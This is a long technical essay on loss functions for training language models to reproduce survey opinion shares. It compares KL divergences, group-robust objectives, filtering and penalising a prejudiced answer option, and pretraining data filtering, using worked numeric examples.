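With 16 samples, the error in the estimated log-probability is 0.03 for an answer the model gives 50% of the time, but 0.36 for one it gives 8% of the time. One method replaces the logarithm with a number calculated in advance for each possible count of an answer among the samples. This reduces the error in the update from the order of 1/K to the order of 1/K², where K is the number of samples, which is proven to be the best possible rate.

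Squared error is easy to estimate from a small group but does little to restore rare answers. KL pushes harder on rare answers, but counting errors distort its reward more. *MaD-RL* found that KL fitted better overall with groups of 16 and 32, although that may not hold for groups of four or eight.

### Rewards for simulated respondents

*Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar reward to a model that reasons before answering OpinionQA questions. The prompt describes one respondent by traits such as age, religion and party. The model writes eight answers and receives one reward for matching that person's actual answer and another for matching the share of people in one of the person's demographic groups who chose each answer.

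Eight answers are too few to estimate those shares, so Ma and colleagues keep a running average for each question and group. Each time the pair comes up, they set the average to 80% of its old value plus 20% of the latest frequencies. The distribution reward is p minus this average. For ordered answers, they use cumulative shares, which corresponds to the squared cumulative loss described earlier.

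The table compares this method with a reward for accuracy alone and with forward KL training on the answer options. Group correlation measures whether demographic groups differ from the overall population in the same direction in the model as in the survey.

| Method | Accuracy | JS divergence | Group correlation | JS divergence, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.9% | 0.169 | 0.218 | 0.120 |
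| Forward KL | 47.2% | 0.008 | 0.077 | 0.031 |
| Accuracy reward | 51.6% | 0.104 | 0.301 | 0.103 |
| Accuracy and distribution rewards | 52.4% | 0.068 | 0.329 | 0.088 |

Adding the distribution reward brought the answers closer to the survey without a clear loss of accuracy. Forward KL still matched the survey shares far better, even on new questions, but it barely distinguished between demographic groups. Giving every respondent the same overall shares produces a divergence of 0.007 and a correlation of about zero, so a low divergence doesn't show that a model represents each group correctly. The comparison with forward KL is also imperfect, because the forward KL model started from a different point and answered without reasoning.

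The accuracy reward probably causes much of the remaining mismatch. Suppose many people share the same description, and their answers to our question follow the survey shares. The accuracy reward for each answer then averages p, and adding the distribution reward, p − q, gives 2p − q. If we treat the options as unordered and ignore the other details of training, the model settles at 72% A, 26% B, 2% C and 0% D. If the distribution reward were ten times as large as the accuracy reward, the model would settle at 52.5%, 27.2%, 14.0% and 6.3%. Ma and colleagues tested only equal weights, so we don't know how much this change would reduce accuracy.

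## Should the loss protect the worst-matched group?

A model can match a population's overall opinions while badly misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose a certain answer. A model that swaps the two figures still gives that answer 50% of the time overall, so its total variation distance is 0 for the population but 0.6 for each group. To prevent this, a developer can measure the mismatch for each group separately and minimise either the average or the largest.

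The effect of protecting the worst-matched group depends on whether the model is told which group to represent. If the prompt names the group, the model can answer differently for each one, so improving the match for one group need not worsen it for another. If the model has to give everyone the same distribution, moving closer to one group usually means moving away from others.

### When the prompt names the group

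Let p_g be the answer shares in group g, and q_g the model's distribution when the prompt names that group. With forward KL, the two objectives are:

average: Σ w(g) KL(p_g||q_g), summed over groups

worst group: the largest KL(p_g||q_g) of any group

The weights w(g) are fixed and sum to one, and might be each group's share of the population. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) calls the second objective the Rawlsian criterion, after the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are justified only if they benefit the worst-off. The comparison is loose, because a group whose opinions a model predicts badly may be rich and powerful.

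*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the basic procedure as computing every group's loss, training only on the group with the highest loss, and repeating. The algorithm that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, proposed for group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the groups' weights gradually instead:

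1. Give every group the same weight, with the weights summing to one.
2. Pick a group at random, then one of its training examples, and compute the loss.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η controls how fast the weights change.
4. Rescale all the weights to sum to one.
5. Update the model to reduce the loss on that example, multiplying the size of the update by the group's weight.
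6. Return to step 2.

Suppose η is 0.1, one group's loss stays at 0.02, and another's stays at 0.10. After the algorithm has picked each group 500 times, the second group has 98% of the weight. In practice, its loss should fall as its weight grows, which slows the shift in weight.

Group DRO has no advantage if the model fits its training data perfectly, since every group's loss is then close to zero under either objective. Sagawa and colleagues found this when they trained models to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were the smallest group. With standard settings, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% under both objectives. With early stopping, it was 25.0% under the average objective and 88.3% under group DRO, and average accuracy was only slightly lower under group DRO, at 91.8% compared with 94.6%. Each photograph has one right answer, unlike an opinion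 question, but a large language model can also memorise the survey shares in its training set. A developer who uses group DRO on surveys should therefore stop training early and check each group on new questions.

The choice of loss inside group DRO also matters. The same predictions minimise cross-entropy and forward KL, but cross-entropy also includes a group's own disagreement. When the model matches every group perfectly, a group that splits evenly over four answers still has a cross-entropy of 1.39, while a group in which 97% choose one answer and 1% choose each of the others has a cross-entropy of 0.17. Group DRO with cross-entropy would concentrate on the divided group, although the model has nothing left to learn about it. With forward KL, the loss is zero for both groups.

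### Why the smallest groups look worst

Sampling noise can make a small group look like the worst-matched one. In one Pew survey that Suh and colleagues used, Hindus, Muslims and atheists each made up less than 1% of respondents. A group with a 0.7% share of a 5,000-person panel has 35 members. On our invented question about a religious minority, a perfect model's expected total variation distance from 35 people's answers is 0.11, compared with 0.02 for a group of 1,000.

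Taking the maximum over groups amplifies sampling error, because it tends to select the group with the least representative sample. Suppose 22 groups have 100 respondents each and the model matches every group's true opinions perfectly. The average measured forward KL on a four-option question is about 0.015, but the highest of the 22 is typically about 0.044.

One remedy is to subtract each group's noise floor, the distance that resampling alone produces. The table does this for the Wasserstein distances of Suh and colleagues' trained Llama 2 7B on OpinionQA. The last column uses a smaller correction, which assumes that the model's errors and the sampling errors are independent, so their squares add.

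| Group | Distance | Noise floor | Distance minus floor | Gentler correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindus | 0.160 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.139 |
| Muslims | 0.159 | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.132 |
| Atheists | 0.118 | 0.035 | 0.083 | 0.113 |
| Republicans | 0.105 | 0.019 | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Women | 0.100 | 0.013 | 0.087 | 0.099 |

Simple subtraction makes women the worst-matched of all 22 groups and moves Muslims near the bottom. But it removes too much when the model's errors are larger than the noise, as they are here. Under the gentler correction, Hindus and Muslims are still the worst matched, by a smaller margin than before. The model probably does represent them less accurately, but these figures can't show by how much. Forward KL avoids this problem because the simple correction described earlier works for errors of any size.

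The correction has the opposite sign on questions the model has memorised. If the model reproduces 35 people's answers exactly, its measured loss is zero, even though those answers differ from the whole group's views. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is an adjustable constant. This gives small groups more weight. In one of their image tasks, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. So a developer should subtract the noise when scoring new questions, but may need to add an allowance when scoring training questions.

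Developers can also require a minimum number of respondents. Czolgowski and Iyasele exclude groups of fewer than ten people, which removes nine of their 72 combinations of country, sex, age and education. Ten is a low threshold, since the 95% interval for a group of that size is about 0.30 wide on a distance scale from 0 to 1. They compensate by ranking groups by the lower end of this interval, so a group counts as badly matched only when the evidence is strong. But a very small group may never meet that standard, however badly the model represents it.

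Shrinking a small group's shares towards the national ones also reduces the noise, but it hides distinctive opinions, as in the earlier example. It is safer to shrink only the group's estimated loss towards the average loss of all groups. This limits the weight a noisy estimate can receive and leaves the opinions the model learns unchanged.

### Methods that train by group

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) minimises the average loss across groups, so it doesn't protect the worst-matched group. It trains a small separate network to predict a group's answers from a few examples. A language model converts each question and answer into a list of numbers. The network takes these lists for some questions, together with the share of the group that chose each answer, and predicts the shares for other questions. Training picks groups at random with equal probability, so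 each group has equal weight in the average.

The network can then make predictions for a new group from that group's answers to 15 or 20 questions, without retraining. On average, it scored 7.1% higher than the next-best method on American groups and 8.4% higher on 14 countries. This is useful for small groups, because the network learns from other groups how opinions on different questions are related. But the predictions come from the added network, so the language model's own answers don't change unless a developer trains it on those predictions.

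Max-min methods aim to improve results for the worst-performing group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, describe earlier work by Chakraborty and colleagues that learns a separate reward model for each subpopulation and then trains one language model to do well on all of them. Their own method needs no reward models. It names the group in the prompt, computes the DPO loss for each group, and adjusts the groups' weights much as group DRO does. On global opinion data, it improved results for the worst-performing groups and narrowed the differences between groups. They acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between worst-group and average performance.

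The DPO loss is a weakness when the goal is to match survey shares. Like cross-entropy, it stays high for a divided group. If a group's preferences split evenly between two answers, the loss can't fall below 0.69, while for a 90/10 split it can fall to 0.33. DPO also exaggerates majorities, as described earlier. The method may therefore represent a small group's most common opinion better while underrepresenting the group's dissenters.

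Suh and colleagues' later results suggest that a worst-group objective may be unnecessary when the prompt names the group. They used ordinary forward KL instead and trained on the same number of examples from each of the 22 groups. For every group, training closed between 38 and 54% of the gap between prompting and the noise floor. They attribute this consistency to the equal numbers of examples, but didn't test this by varying them.

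Czolgowski and Iyasele tried to help the worst-matched groups directly. Their prompts described a person from one of 63 groups in the United States, Slovakia or China, and asked how important God is in that person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. They then fine-tuned each of two models on the most common answers that its five worst-matched groups gave to non-religious questions. Bielik, a Polish model, had its worst matches among Americans, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B had its worst among Chinese people. The table shows the average change in Wasserstein distance, where a negative number is an improvement.

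| Type of person | Bielik | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The five targets | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Americans not targeted | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Chinese not targeted | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |

Bielik's match with all five target groups improved, but its answers became more religious for nearly every group. This moved them closer to Slovaks' answers but further from those of Chinese people, 52% of whom chose 1, the least religious answer. Afterwards, Bielik's five worst-matched groups were all older Chinese people, and the largest distance among the worst five had risen from 0.365 to 0.439. The average change for groups outside the five targets was small and not statistically significant, so an overall score would have hidden these worse matches.

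This study covers one question and two fairly small models, and training on the most common answers gives a model no information about the shares of the other answers. The study also chose its target groups only once, whereas group DRO would have given the Chinese groups more weight as soon as their losses rose. The results are therefore a good argument against training only on the worst groups, but they don't show that a worst-group objective would fail.

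### One distribution for everyone

Although the prompts described each type of person, Bielik's training shifted most of its answers in the same direction. A general assistant with no information about its user cannot tell groups apart, so it has to use a single distribution q for everyone. The divergence then determines how q combines the groups' distributions. In the earlier example of two countries, forward KL gave an arithmetic mean and reverse KL gave a geometric mean, and the same holds for any number of groups of any size.

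With forward KL, the part of the average loss that depends on q is

−Σ [Σ w(g) p_g(i)] log q(i)

where the inner sum runs over groups and the outer one over answers. This is the cross-entropy for the groups' average shares, so the best q is the weighted arithmetic mean:

q(i) = Σ w(g) p_g(i)

With reverse KL, the average loss is

Σ q(i) [log q(i) − Σ w(g) log p_g(i)]

Here the groups' logarithms are averaged instead of their shares. The best q is the weighted geometric mean, in which Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one:

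q(i) = (1/Z) × the product over groups of p_g(i)^w(g)

Suppose 10% of one group and 0.1% of another, equally large group answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, but the rescaled geometric mean is 1.0%, so the second group comes close to vetoing the view under reverse KL.

Jensen-Shannon divergence gives a different compromise, about 3.5%. Total variation has no single best answer, because every share between 0.1% and 10% has the same average distance from the groups. If one group were larger, the best answer under total variation would be that group's share.

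The worst-group version of forward KL minimises the largest KL(p_g||q) over q. The solution is again an arithmetic mean, but its weights depend on the groups' opinions rather than their sizes. The weights maximise the average divergence from the groups to their own mean. The groups with positive weight then all have the same loss, and no other group has a higher one.

The next table adds a second case, in which 60% of a small group hold a view, compared with 1% of everyone else. The small group is 5% of the population.

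| Objective | 10% and 0.1%, equal groups | 60% of a small group, 1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average forward KL | 5.05% | 3.95% |
| Average reverse KL | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Worst-group forward KL | 3.9% | 26% |
| Worst-group reverse KL | 2.2% | 18% |

In the second case, 3.95% of the population holds the view, but worst-group forward KL gives it 26% because it weights the small group as if it were 42% of the population. The small group's loss falls from 1.28 to 0.26, while everyone else's rises from 0.016 to 0.26.

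If the view is a small religious community's wish for an exemption from some law, average reverse KL nearly removes it, and the worst-group objective makes it much more prominent than it is in the country. The same figures apply to a prejudice common only in that community, so the worst-group objective would lead the assistant to express the prejudice in about a quarter of its answers. A developer who wants the model to reflect the whole population should use average forward KL weighted by the groups' population shares, because it is the only one of the four objectives that reproduces the view's true share.

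The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if every component of a mixture counts equally, splitting one perspective into two increases its influence. Weighting by population size avoids this. Duplicating a group exactly doesn't change a worst-group objective, but dividing the population more finely can create a tiny group with extreme opinions, which may then determine the compromise for everyone.

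### When the worst-matched group holds the harmful view

Developers usually train assistants not to express prejudice, so the groups in which prejudice is most common may well be the ones the model matches worst. The table below shows the consequences for our four-option question when the prompt names the group. In each row, the model makes one error and keeps the other answers in proportion.

| Group's opinion | Model's answers | Forward KL |
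|---|---|---|
| 30% choose D (no equal rights) | D 1% of the time | 0.78 |
| 3% choose D | D 1% of the time | 0.013 |
| 30% choose C (programmes end) | C 15% of the time | 0.072 |

Group DRO would soon give the first group nearly all the weight and train the model to oppose equal rights for the minority more often when it answers as the first group. If the developer prevents this by holding D at 1%, the first group's loss can't fall below 0.78. That group then keeps the highest weight throughout training, and the model learns little about the third group, whose lawful dissent it expresses only half as often as it should.

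The developer can avoid this by leaving D out of both the survey and the model's distribution, and rescaling the other three answers to sum to one, before computing each group's loss. The first two groups' losses are then zero, and the third group becomes the worst matched. The developer has to monitor D separately.

Zhao and colleagues warn that their method can match a group's preferences even if those preferences are harmful. This is a reason to leave D out of an assistant's objective, but a model that simulates survey respondents still needs D.

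A worst-group objective also does not protect the people whom a prejudice targets. It measures how accurately the model reproduces each group's opinions, not how the model's answers affect that group. The model could match the religious minority in our question better than any other group and still give other users the answer that members of that minority should not have equal rights.

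## Should harmful views be taken out of the target or penalised during training?

A designer who has labelled an answer as harmful can filter it out of the target or penalise it during training. To filter, the designer deletes the answer from the survey shares, rescales the others to sum to one, and trains the model on the result. Penalising keeps the survey shares as the target but adds a penalty to the loss whenever the model gives the harmful answer. For multiple-choice questions the two methods are closely related, and the divergence determines how much probability a penalised model still gives the harmful answer.

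### Filtering the survey shares

To filter D (no equal rights) out of our invented question, we divide the other three shares by 0.92.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 50% | 27% | 15% | 8% |
| Filtered target | 54.3% | 29.3% | 16.3% | 0% |

As calculated earlier for a model that never gives D, the filtered shares' distance from the survey is 0.08 in total variation, 0.083 in reverse KL and infinite in forward KL. A developer who filters the target therefore can't use forward KL to the original survey to judge the model, because the score gets worse as the model gets closer to the filtered target.

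Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use the same construction to keep only correct mathematical proofs. They note that the filtered distribution is the closest one to the original, by reverse KL, that never gives an unwanted answer. This is easy to check. If f is the filtered target and q never gives D, then

KL(q||p) = KL(q||f) − log(0.92)

The last term is constant, so the minimum is at q = f.

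Filtering changes the answers drastically when the prejudice is popular. If 60% of people chose the harmful answer, D, and 25, 10 and 5% chose the others, the filtered model would give the second most popular answer 62.5% of the time. On a yes-or-no question with one harmful answer, it would always give the other one.

Training on the filtered target also doesn't bring D to zero immediately. Softmax gives every option some probability, so reverse KL to the filtered target is always infinite, and the developer has to use something like forward KL. The slope of forward KL with respect to D's logit is now q(D), which shrinks from 0.08 at the start to 0.001 once D has fallen to 0.1%. A short training run will therefore leave the model with some of the prejudice.

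For free text, Kruszewski and colleagues trained models to match the filtered target using divergences between forward and reverse KL. In their theorem-proving test, models trained near forward KL were best at finding at least one valid proof in 256 attempts, while those trained near reverse KL were best on a single attempt. By analogy, forward KL should keep more of the rare acceptable opinions and reverse KL should produce fewer unacceptable ones, but results on proofs are only weak evidence about opinions.

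A developer can also filter answers as the model gives them. The software draws an answer from a model that matches the survey, and if the answer is D, discards it and draws again. This takes 1.09 draws per answer on average and reproduces the filtered shares exactly. However, anyone who has the model can skip the filter.

### How much a penalty leaves behind

The penalised loss is

D(p, q) + λh

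where D(p, q) is the divergence, h is the model's total probability on harmful answers, and λ is the weight of the penalty. On our question h is just q(D). The divergence pulls h towards 8% and the penalty pulls it towards zero.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) solves this problem for correct and incorrect responses, which we can treat as harmless and harmful. It splits forward KL into a term for the total share of incorrect responses and terms for how the model divides its probability within each set. The penalty affects only that total share, so the best model keeps A, B and C in their survey proportions. The same is true under reverse KL.

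To find h, we can compare the penalty with the price of moving a little more probability off D:

forward KL: 0.08/h − 0.92/(1 − h)

reverse KL: log(0.08/h) − log(0.92/(1 − h))

total variation: 1

The model settles where the price equals λ. As D becomes rare, the price rises in proportion to 1/h under forward KL, rises only logarithmically under reverse KL, and doesn't rise at all under total variation. Solving for h gives

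forward KL: h = [1 + λ − √((1 + λ)² − 0.32λ)] / (2λ)

reverse KL: h/(1 − h) = (0.08/0.92) × exp(−λ)

The table shows D's remaining share, with Jensen-Shannon divergence added.

| Penalty weight λ | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 5.4% | 5.0% | 1.9% | 8% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 1.2% | 0.08% | 0% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.06% | 0.0002% | 0% |
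| 10 | 0.7% | 0.0004% | under 0.0001% | 0% |

Doubling λ from 5 to 10 roughly halves D's share under forward KL but cuts it by a factor of about 150 under reverse KL. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a bound for forward KL penalties which, applied to our question, limits D's share to at most 0.08/λ. The true share is close to that bound when λ is large. Forward KL therefore needs a much larger penalty to reduce D's share to 0.1%, since λ must be 79, compared with 4.5 under reverse KL.

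The columns are not fully comparable. Near the target, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter as large as KL, so the same λ gives the penalty more weight relative to it. The rate at which each column declines is more informative, and it is exponential for both Jensen-Shannon and reverse KL.

Under total variation, moving one percentage point of probability off D adds 0.01 to the distance and reduces the penalty by 0.01λ. The penalty therefore has no effect until λ exceeds 1, and above that it removes D entirely. No value of λ will hold D at, say, 1%. The Wasserstein distance with equal gaps has the same threshold, or a third of it if the developer divides the distance by 3, and, as before, it moves all of D's probability to C.

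Forward KL suppresses penalised views less, which is useful when a view is wrongly labelled harmful. If the developer mistakenly penalises C instead of D with a weight of 2, the model still gives C 5.2% of the time under forward KL, compared with 2.3% under reverse KL and 0% under total variation.

The same weight also produces very different results on different questions. When λ is 2, a prejudice that 60% of people hold still makes up 24% of answers under forward KL and 17% under reverse KL. A developer who wants every prejudice to be equally rare needs a separate weight for each question, or a fixed limit.

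### Writing the penalty as a target

Under reverse KL, a penalty is equivalent to a partial filter. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, also derive the optimum given earlier for a reward with a reverse KL penalty. If we put the survey in place of the original model, set β to 1, and give D a reward of −λ and every other answer zero, that optimum becomes

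p_λ(i) ∝ p(i) exp(−λ) for harmful answers, and p(i) for the others

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that the penalised loss equals KL(q||p_λ) plus a constant. At λ = 2, the target p_λ is 53.7% A, 29.0% B, 16.1% C and 1.2% D. As λ grows, the target approaches the fully filtered one, and Kruszewski and colleagues also prove this limit.

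For multiple-choice questions, the developer can therefore calculate these shares and train on them with ordinary cross-entropy. This seems better than a penalty because anyone who reads the target can see that the developer reduced D from 8% to 1.2%. A published λ means little unless the reader also knows the divergence, the survey share and when training stopped. Korbak and colleagues similarly complain that the usual KL penalty leaves the target implicit and that β has no clear meaning.

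Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) had already developed explicit targets for whole texts in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. Their targets can include pointwise constraints, which every text must meet, such as being about sport. They can also include distributional constraints, which set the share of texts with some property, such as half mentioning a female character. The target is the distribution closest to the original model, measured by reverse KL, among those that satisfy all the constraints.

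This target is an energy-based model, a formula that gives each text a score without requiring the scores to sum to one. Pointwise constraints alone filter the original distribution. Distributional constraints multiply each text's probability by an exponential weight, which Khalifa and colleagues estimate from samples. The formula can't generate text, so they train a second model, starting from OpenAI's GPT-2, to match it by minimising forward KL. "No text may deny the minority equal rights" is a pointwise constraint, and "1% of texts may" is a distributional one that gives D a weight of exp(−2.15).

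*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* also avoids the conflict between penalty and divergence, by comparing the two distributions only after removing the incorrect responses from both. On our question, even a small penalty would then drive D to zero, and the best model would match the filtered target. In the paper's simulation with many correct answers, this method preserved their original proportions better than forward KL, reverse KL or Jensen-Shannon penalties did at a similar level of correctness.

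Removing D entirely weakens claims about representation. Wu and Bodhwani say that evidence for distributional pluralism should include support preservation (whether the answers people give remain possible) as well as matching shares. A filtered model fails the test of support preservation by design. A model that gives D 1.2% of the time passes, although it still misstates how common D is.

### Labelling answers or labelling text

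To filter a survey, someone has to judge each answer option once. A small team could read every question in OpinionQA and publish a list of what it removed. There are too many texts to judge by hand, so a developer needs a classifier, a model that estimates whether a text is harmful.

Classifier errors limit both methods. Suppose people answer our question in their own words, and the classifier misses 20% of the texts expressing D and wrongly flags 10% of those expressing C. If the developer discards every flagged text, D still makes up 1.7% of the target, and C falls to 14.7% instead of rising to 16.3%. Under KL, increasing the penalty can't bring D below 1.7% either, because the penalty never applies to the texts the classifier misses.

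A filter may also wrongly remove text by or about the people it should protect. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared filters that developers use to remove harmful content from training text. The rule-based and classifier-based filters consistently removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. A filter for hostility to a religious minority might similarly remove much of what members of that minority write about their own lives, a risk that does not arise when deleting option D from a survey.

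A classifier has the advantage of working on questions that no pollster has asked. For example, a user might ask whether the minority should be allowed to build places of worship. A filtered survey target does not cover this question, so the developer has to hope that the model generalises from the questions it was trained on. Suh and colleagues showed that training on survey shares improves the match on new questions, but they trained models to reproduce opinion, not to suppress part of it. A penalty needs no survey shares, so a developer can apply it to any prompt and check the generated answers.

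### Removing whole viewpoints

A developer could also filter out viewpoints instead of individual answers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents a population by a small ensemble of reward functions, each of which scores responses from one consistent point of view. The ensemble is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the functions that prefer the first have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. A developer then fine-tunes one language model for each function, and the software picks a model at random, with probabilities set by the weights.

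On four data sets, ensembles of two to four functions matched people's votes better than the best possible single function could, and the gains tapered off at about six. With so few functions, a developer can inspect each one.

Halpern and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated ensemble may still contain functions that represent extreme or undesirable viewpoints. They define a function's disagreement score as how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen person about which of two responses is better. They prove that a developer can remove functions with unusually high scores with only a bounded loss of calibration.

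This result gives little help with prejudice. To count as an outlier, a function must have a score, meaning the rate at which it disagrees with people, of more than twice the lowest possible score, plus a margin. In one of the paper's data sets, the average majority was only 63%, so every function disagrees with people between about 37% and 63% of the time, and none could reach the threshold of at least 74%. Even where people agree more, the score measures unpopularity across all questions, so it would miss a viewpoint that is ordinary except for its hostility to one minority, and it might flag one that is unusual but harmless.

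Choosing the components by hand would fix the labelling problem but could also remove lawful opinions. Suppose a component with 8% of the weight denies the minority equal rights and also accounts for 8 of the 20 percentage points of support for lower public borrowing. Removing it cuts that support to 13% after the remaining weights are rescaled, whereas deleting answer D from the survey affects only the question about rights. For the most sensitive issues, Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the population's views.

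### Filtering the text a model learns from

Changing the survey target does not undo pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, some of it prejudiced. The model can therefore probably still recognise the harmful view and describe who holds it. Filtering the pretraining text is a much stronger intervention, and the evidence on whether it helps is mixed.

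Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum where abuse is common. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic language. They also produced more toxic language at first, but later training and other controls reduced it more effectively. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts about 13 demographic groups.

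| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal signals away from toxicity as it generates text. The last row overstates the benefit of training on 4chan text, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than it damaged the clean model's. But the 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and was also damaged less. The benefit under steering began to shrink when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

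The case for filtering comes mainly from work on dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the pretraining text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model suppressed harmful capabilities through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning intended to restore them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for unwanted knowledge. Removing individual tokens damaged other abilities less than removing whole documents, and the largest filtered models needed 7,000 times as much computation as unfiltered models to reach the same level in medicine. Rathi and Radford could still align the filtered models on medical topics, so a model may not need extensive exposure to a subject to be trained to handle it properly.

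*DETER* (2026) compared filtering with active suppression, which trains the model against medical text during pretraining. In a small model, suppression alone made the knowledge harder to restore, but combining it with filtering reduced general ability much less than suppression alone. Without filtering, ordinary training teaches the medical content while suppression counteracts it, much as the penalty can counteract the divergence term in our loss. Neither method was hard to undo in absolute terms. In the largest model, fine-tuning on 0.10 million tokens of medical literature reversed filtering, and 2.09 million tokens reversed suppression.

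These results transfer poorly to opinions. Medical expertise takes a lot of text to learn, but a model can state a prejudice in one sentence using ordinary words. Filtering probably can't remove that ability, and it may make the model worse at recognising prejudice. Li and colleagues' findings are more relevant to an assistant that should describe public opinion accurately but rarely voice D, although their models were small and toxic language isn't the same as a survey answer.

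*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes a way to keep unwanted text in the training data without teaching the model to produce it by default. Developers attach a score to each piece of pretraining text, train the model to predict text given its score, and ask for a good score when using the model. Korbak found that this gave better alignment and more resistance to attack than the other pretraining objectives he tested. Two similar labelling methods gave Li and colleagues less consistent results, roughly halving toxicity on one test but barely changing it on another.

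The same idea could suit a model that serves both researchers and the public. The developer would train it on the full survey shares when the prompt asks for a simulated respondent, and on the filtered shares when it asks for the assistant's own answer. The model would then give D 8% of the time when simulating a respondent and almost never when answering as the assistant. Any user who can ask for a simulated respondent could get D as often as a researcher does, so the protection would depend on who can ask for one.

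## How can a loss punish overproducing harmful views more than underproducing them?

The penalty in the previous section lowers the share of a harmful answer even when the model could match the survey exactly. A designer may want a milder penalty, under which the model matches the survey where it can and otherwise gives the harmful answer too rarely rather than too often. This requires a loss that is higher for overproduction than for underproduction but still lowest when q equals p. Some obvious ways of adding this asymmetry move the minimum away from p, and one of them makes the model more prejudiced than the public.

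### Weights that move the optimum

A designer might start by multiplying the harmful answer's term in the loss by a weight. With forward KL, this gives Σ w(i) p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)), which is lowest at

q(i) = w(i) p(i) / Σ w(j) p(j)

On our invented question about a religious minority, a weight of 5 on D (no equal rights) and 1 on the other answers raises D from 8% to 30.3%. The weight has the same effect as counting every respondent who chose D five times, so if 8 of 100 respondents chose D, the model learns from 40 such answers out of 132. The weighting backfires because D's term in forward KL is large when the model gives D too rarely, so the weight mainly punishes underproduction.

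Weighting reverse KL, Σ w(i) q(i) log(q(i)/p(i)), moves the optimum the other way.

| Loss, with a weight of 5 on D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 50% | 27% | 15% | 8% |
| Weighted forward KL | 37.9% | 20.5% | 11.4% | 30.3% |
| Weighted reverse KL | 52.4% | 28.3% | 15.7% | 3.6% |

D's term in reverse KL is negative when the model gives D less often than people do, so multiplying that term by 5 rewards the model for underproducing D. The reward is greatest when the model gives D at a rate of p/e, about 37% of the survey share. Even a very large weight therefore can't push D below 2.9%, and a prejudice that 60% of people hold would stay at 22% or more.

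Each weighted sum is zero when q equals p, but at the shares in the table it is −0.28 for forward KL and −0.10 for reverse KL. Because both values are below zero, neither loss has its minimum at p.

A weight below 1 on forward KL reduces D. With a weight of 0.2, the optimum is 1.7%. This is equivalent to the partly filtered target from the previous section, so a developer who uses it should say that the model is no longer trained to match the survey.

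Weather and economic forecasters met the same problem when they tried to judge forecasts mainly on rare, costly events such as storms and recessions. Holzmann and Klar (2017) recount in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* that a weighted log score proposed by Amisano and Giacomini in 2007 favoured forecasts that gave the region of interest too much probability. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) present the general result in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and credit it to Gneiting and Ranjan. If a developer multiplies any proper loss on individual outcomes by a weight that depends on the outcome, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is proportional to the weight times the true probability.

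Judging forecasts only when disaster struck is an extreme case of such weighting. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma, because always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy. They simulated a perfect forecaster, who knew the distribution of each outcome, and an "extremist", who shifted every forecast upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. Across all outcomes, the average log score (lower is better) was 1.22 for the perfect forecaster and 5.90 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 1.88 against the perfect forecaster's 2.30.

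A developer would make this mistake by testing a model only on respondents who chose D. Cross-entropy on those respondents is 2.53 for a model that matches the survey perfectly and zero for a model that always answers D, which denies the minority equal rights.

### Losses that keep the survey as the target

Adding two terms to weighted forward KL repairs it:

Σ w(i) [p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)) − p(i) + q(i)]

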